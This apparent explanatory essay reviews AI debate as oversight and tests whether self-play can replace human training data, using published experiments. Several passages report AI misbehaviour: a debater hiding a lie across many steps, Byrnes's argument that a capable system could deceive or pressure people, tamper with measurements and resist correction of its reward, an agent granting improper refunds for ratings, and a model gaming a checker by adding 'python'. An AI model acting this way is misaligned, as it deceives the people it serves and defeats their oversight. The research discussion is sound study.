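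Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a debate could in theory let a judge settle far harder problems than the judge could check alone. They also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier judged handwritten digits from only six pixels each. It identified 59.4 per cent of digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on data from self-play and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. They found no such benefit from training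 a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. Their judge was a language model, so the results do not show how people would respond to debaters trained this way.

Debate helps less when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate clearly improved a weaker model's judgements when only the debaters could see the relevant text. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with having the judge answer directly.

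A more basic problem is that the honest debater may be unable to find the lie. It can calculate every subtotal in the example above, but in a real dispute, a dishonest debater could break a false claim into dozens of plausible steps without either side knowing which one is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but their proof assumes that tiny changes in the estimated probability of each step don't change the answer too much.

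Human judges, like model judges, can make mistakes or prefer a confident speaker. Training a debater to win could make it better at exploiting those weaknesses as well as at finding errors. Debate lets people oversee more work with each judgement, but its results still depend on how good those judgements are.

### Can people's reactions keep a reward safe?

Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to learn mainly from experience, but they still see a role for people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they suggest building rewards from measurements of the world and using human feedback to decide which measurements matter. If someone asks for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the person later seems unhappy with the results, the system would change how much each measurement counts.

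Silver and Sutton argue that an AI that can change its reward could be safer than one with a fixed goal. A system told to produce paperclips could notice that people were becoming worried and change its reward long before it used up the world's resources. They accept that such corrections would be imperfect, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods. But they expect that trial and error could correct many mistakes. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow such systems' self-improvement.

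In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the proposal does not explain how to write a reward that a highly capable system would not subvert. If the reward depends on people appearing satisfied, the system could deceive them, pressure them or interfere with the measurements. It might also resist a change to its reward, because the change would make it less successful at achieving its current goals.

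Byrnes accepts that developers can often fix a bad reward by watching what a system does and trying again, as *Language Self-Play* did when its model answered most requests in Python. He worries that this depends on people being able to see the fault and on the system being unable to prevent the repair. A system that understood its situation could behave well until people could no longer correct it.

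An experiment by Shao and colleagues shows a mild version of the first problem. They had a language model act as a customer-service agent for 100 rounds with simulated customers, storing its past actions and the ratings it received. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its behaviour on test questions suddenly became much less safe. The ratings reinforced the mistake because the customers who gave them benefited from it, while the company paid.

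Silver and Sutton could reply that the company's reaction should count too, and in this case adding it would probably help, because the agent was not hiding anything and its owners would soon notice the missing money. Byrnes's argument concerns systems capable enough to conceal the loss or influence the people who would object to it. Correcting today's agents doesn't settle whether those systems could be corrected, because it relies on owners being able to see the loss and object to it, which he expects to change.

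## What evidence would show that human data has been replaced?

To prove that self-play has replaced human data, a developer has to show that people did not supply the same information in another form, and that the resulting system works as well as one trained on the human data. A higher test score is not enough to show either. Some language models score much higher even after training with rewards that carry no information about which answers are right.

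### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five different rewards for reinforcement learning on copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
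| The most common of the starting model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

If the coin toss shows how much this kind of training adds without information about correctness, the correct answers added only the remaining 7.7 points.

A coin toss favours no answer on average, so the gain needs an explanation. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. They argue that the limit favours whatever the model already tends to do.

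This model often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without code 28.0 per cent. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to more than 90 per cent. That increase cannot fully explain the model's improvement, because it reached 70.8 per cent with random rewards, and using code every time at the same accuracy would have given only 60.9 per cent.

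The same rewards did little for other model families. OLMo2 models clearly improved only when rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers usually left Llama models about the same or made them worse.

### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen models had seen the test questions in pretraining. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent without having seen the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly.

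Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewards for correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that the random rewards had mainly helped the model recall answers it had already seen.

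Later experiments suggest that memorisation is only part of the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that the limit in GRPO makes a model's answers less varied but does not teach it anything useful. They think accuracy matters more. Random rewards do less harm to a model that gets seven of eight answers right, because a coin toss could reward only one wrong answer. They also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help.

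Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this account with two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. One came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from soon after the start of mid-training, in which developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. Both checkpoints trained on the same answers and random rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was equal. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points on newly generated problems and the earlier one gained 2.9. With the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6.

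In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent.

The researchers disagree about the mechanism, but rewards assigned by coin toss cannot teach a model mathematics. The models must have already learned, from text that people wrote or selected, most of what they used to solve more problems. Self-play could raise a strong base model's score in the same way, even if the challenger's tasks taught it very little.

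### Seven tests for a replacement claim

A reader can check a claim of replacement by looking for the following evidence.

| Test | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| A list of every human input, including prompts, filters and settings | People supplied the missing information in another form |
| A second model trained on human data, with equal computing and tuning | Ordinary training would have worked as well or better |
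| The same experiment on several families of base model | The gain depends on one family's pretraining |
| Questions that the base model cannot have seen | The model remembered the answers |
| A run that continues until scores level off or fall | An early gain comes before a collapse |
| A search for opponents or inputs that exploit the system | The system does well only against copies of itself |
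| Evaluation by people, if people will use the system | Programs like the results but people do not |

### A fair comparison with human data

The model trained on human data should start from the same base model as the self-play model and use the same total amount of computing. If self-play uses half its computing to write tasks, the human-data model should be able to use that half for more practice. A full comparison would also include the cost. Wei and colleagues used 512 high-end GPUs for a standard run of Self-play SWE-RL, 448 of them to generate the model's attempts, so training without human labels still cost money.

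Equal tuning is harder to achieve. Wei and colleagues reasonably gave both of their models the same settings, but settings that suit self-play may not suit training on human tasks. Bailey and colleagues did more to help the baselines in their theorem-proving experiment. They tried four learning rates for each of three ordinary reinforcement learning methods, then used the best method's rate for self-play without tuning self-play separately. That makes self-play's advantage more convincing. However, both sides trained on the same human-derived theorems, so the experiment shows that self-made theorems can add to human ones, but not whether they can replace them.

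A third model trained with random rewards would show how much of the gain requires correct feedback. Cowsik and colleagues ran a similar test in Self-Play Pretraining by shuffling the challenger's rewards, and much of the benefit on text remained.

Developers should also repeat each run and report the average. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Reporting only the best run would have greatly overstated the typical gain.

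The starting score also matters. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made Qwen's base models perform much worse. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already achieve without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples, which takes almost no effort to try.

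### Other models and new questions

Testing several model families is especially important when a system makes its own labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments that replaced some correct training answers with the model's own most common wrong answers, which are the same kind of mistake as R-Zero's false pseudo-labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70 per cent of the labels were wrong, but a Llama model did worse once the share reached 50 per cent. Qwen also struggled on graph problems at 50 per cent. A method that works despite bad labels in one model family or subject may therefore fail in another.

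Self-play can work outside the Qwen family, since Absolute Zero also improved a Llama model, although by less than it improved the Qwen models. But Absolute Zero's best results came from the Qwen2.5 family, in which Wu and colleagues found contamination. Testing on new questions would make those results more convincing.

Results can change considerably on new questions. Shao and colleagues tested their models on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The test has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Detecting small differences would require a much larger set of new questions.

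Even a new benchmark can accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that mark answers. In one study, an attacker that could revise its attempts found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified issues. One of the main results for Self-play SWE-RL came from this benchmark. The weakness probably affects models trained on human tasks too, since they also learn to pass tests. Somebody would have to inspect the repairs or write stronger tests to find out how many work.

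### How long does a run need to be?

R-Zero improved for a few rounds and then got worse, so a short experiment would have made it look more successful than it was. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary training with majority-vote labels. The labels became steadily less accurate before the model's performance fell sharply. Excluding the wrong labels stabilised performance, which suggests that they caused the decline.

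Bailey and colleagues ran their system for more than 230 passes through the original theorems and estimated its ceiling with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R(C) is the share of theorems proved after C attempts. R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the number of attempts needed to get halfway there, and B controls the steepness. Suppose R₀ is 40 per cent, A is 68 per cent and B is 1. The solver will have proved 54 per cent of the theorems at C_mid, but only about 62 per cent after four times as many attempts. Progress can therefore look almost finished well before it reaches the ceiling.

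The estimate was fairly stable. Leaving out the last 30 per cent of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6 per cent. However, the measure counts a theorem as proved even if the solver can no longer prove it. Bailey and colleagues also tracked how many theorems the current solver could prove in eight attempts, and this number kept rising.

The length of a run can change which method appears better. When the same researchers compared their system with STP, an earlier self-play method for proving theorems, theirs did better only after about a million attempts.

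Developers should also report each skill separately during a long run and check the solver's training answers against an independent source. In the leaky-gate experiment of Pu and colleagues, an average over several tests hid the near-total loss of one skill.

### Searching for weaknesses

The attacks on KataGo showed that a game program can beat every ordinary opponent and still lose to one trained to exploit it. A developer who claims that self-play has produced a robust system should train new attackers against the finished system and report how much computing power the attackers used. If the attackers fail, the system may still have weaknesses they did not find.

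A similar search makes sense for verifiers, because a low error rate does not guarantee safe training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. In another experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but the model could trigger the checker's error in any answer by adding "python".

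A developer could look for such faults before training by having another model try to earn rewards with deliberately wrong answers. The search should continue during training, because the solver may discover tricks that the other model missed.

### When people are the users

People have to help evaluate a system that will work with them or write for them. For the averaging function, programmers could compare repairs from a self-play model and a model trained on human tasks, without knowing which model wrote which, and say which they would accept into their own code. This would check whether a repair suits its purpose as well as whether it passes the tests.

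If 100 programmers each compare one pair and split evenly, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the self-play model could be noticeably worse without the test detecting it. To claim that the two are equally good, developers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough comparisons to rule it out.

The test should also last long enough for people to notice communication problems. Wei and colleagues compare the private language that self-play can produce to a software team's acronyms, which outsiders cannot understand. People may adapt to a system's odd language, so its developers should test it with new users as well as experienced ones.

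If developers use these evaluations to choose the next version, the evaluations become human input to training. The developers would then need a new group of people for the final test.

### An audit of five systems

People supplied much of the method for making tasks in Self-play SWE-RL, even though they did not write each task. Wei and colleagues describe its input as little more than code repositories in working sandboxes, but those repositories also include people's tests and past fixes. The prompts add step-by-step instructions for finding tests, breaking the code and hiding the bug.

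Self-Guided Self-Play, a theorem-proving system by Bailey and colleagues, also relied on other models. Two existing provers helped remove easy and false theorems from its human-derived collection, and GPT-5 mini removed others that it classified as impossible to prove.

The Guide rates the challenger's theorems using scoring rules that people shaped by reading examples from a trial run. At first, the Guide gave its scores in the required format only 54.7 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on 2,048 outputs from GPT-4.1 mini raised this to more than 99 per cent. This was meant to teach the format, but the outputs also contained scores, so the Guide may have learned some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

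Self-Play Pretraining used no human data to update its networks, but Cowsik and colleagues chose some of its settings based on loss on web text and DNA. They also chose the challenger's reward after trying several alternatives. These choices gave the system much less information than training on text would have. Choosing one of 1,000 combinations of settings conveys at most about 10 bits, which could not teach a network English. The selection could still favour settings that happen to work well on English, so testing on completely separate data would be better.

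For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues supplied a pretrained model, the prompts and limits on difficulty, but no questions or answers.

The table combines these inputs with the results described earlier. The last column gives the strongest of the three replacement claims that the evidence supports.

| System | Main human inputs | Most relevant result | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, scoring, board symmetries, network design and settings | Beat a similar program that had started from human games | No human data at all, for playing strength in Go |
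| R-Zero | Pretrained model, prompts, difficulty limits and settings | Improved for a few rounds, but scored below training on a large human collection | No human tasks or verdicts, for a temporary improvement |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Fine-tuned model, code, tests, past fixes, prompts and settings | Stayed ahead of a model trained on human tasks | No new human labels |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Pretrained prover, human-derived theorems, Guide's rules and settings | Proved more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same set | No new human labels |
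| Self-Play Pretraining | Machine instructions, reward design, and settings chosen using text and DNA | Learned patterns that help predict human data, but predicted text poorly | No human data at all in the training updates, but not a replacement for pretraining |

R-Zero uses less human input than Self-play SWE-RL, but the evidence that it can replace the input it omits is weaker, because it scored below a model trained on human examples in the R-Few experiments. Self-play SWE-RL outperformed its human-data baseline. That result would be more convincing if the lead held in several model families, with each method tuned separately.

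Self-Guided Self-Play most needs a test on new theorems, because Bailey and colleagues measured success on the theorems used in training. The next step for Self-Play Pretraining is to train much larger models and compare them with models trained on text using the same amount of compute.
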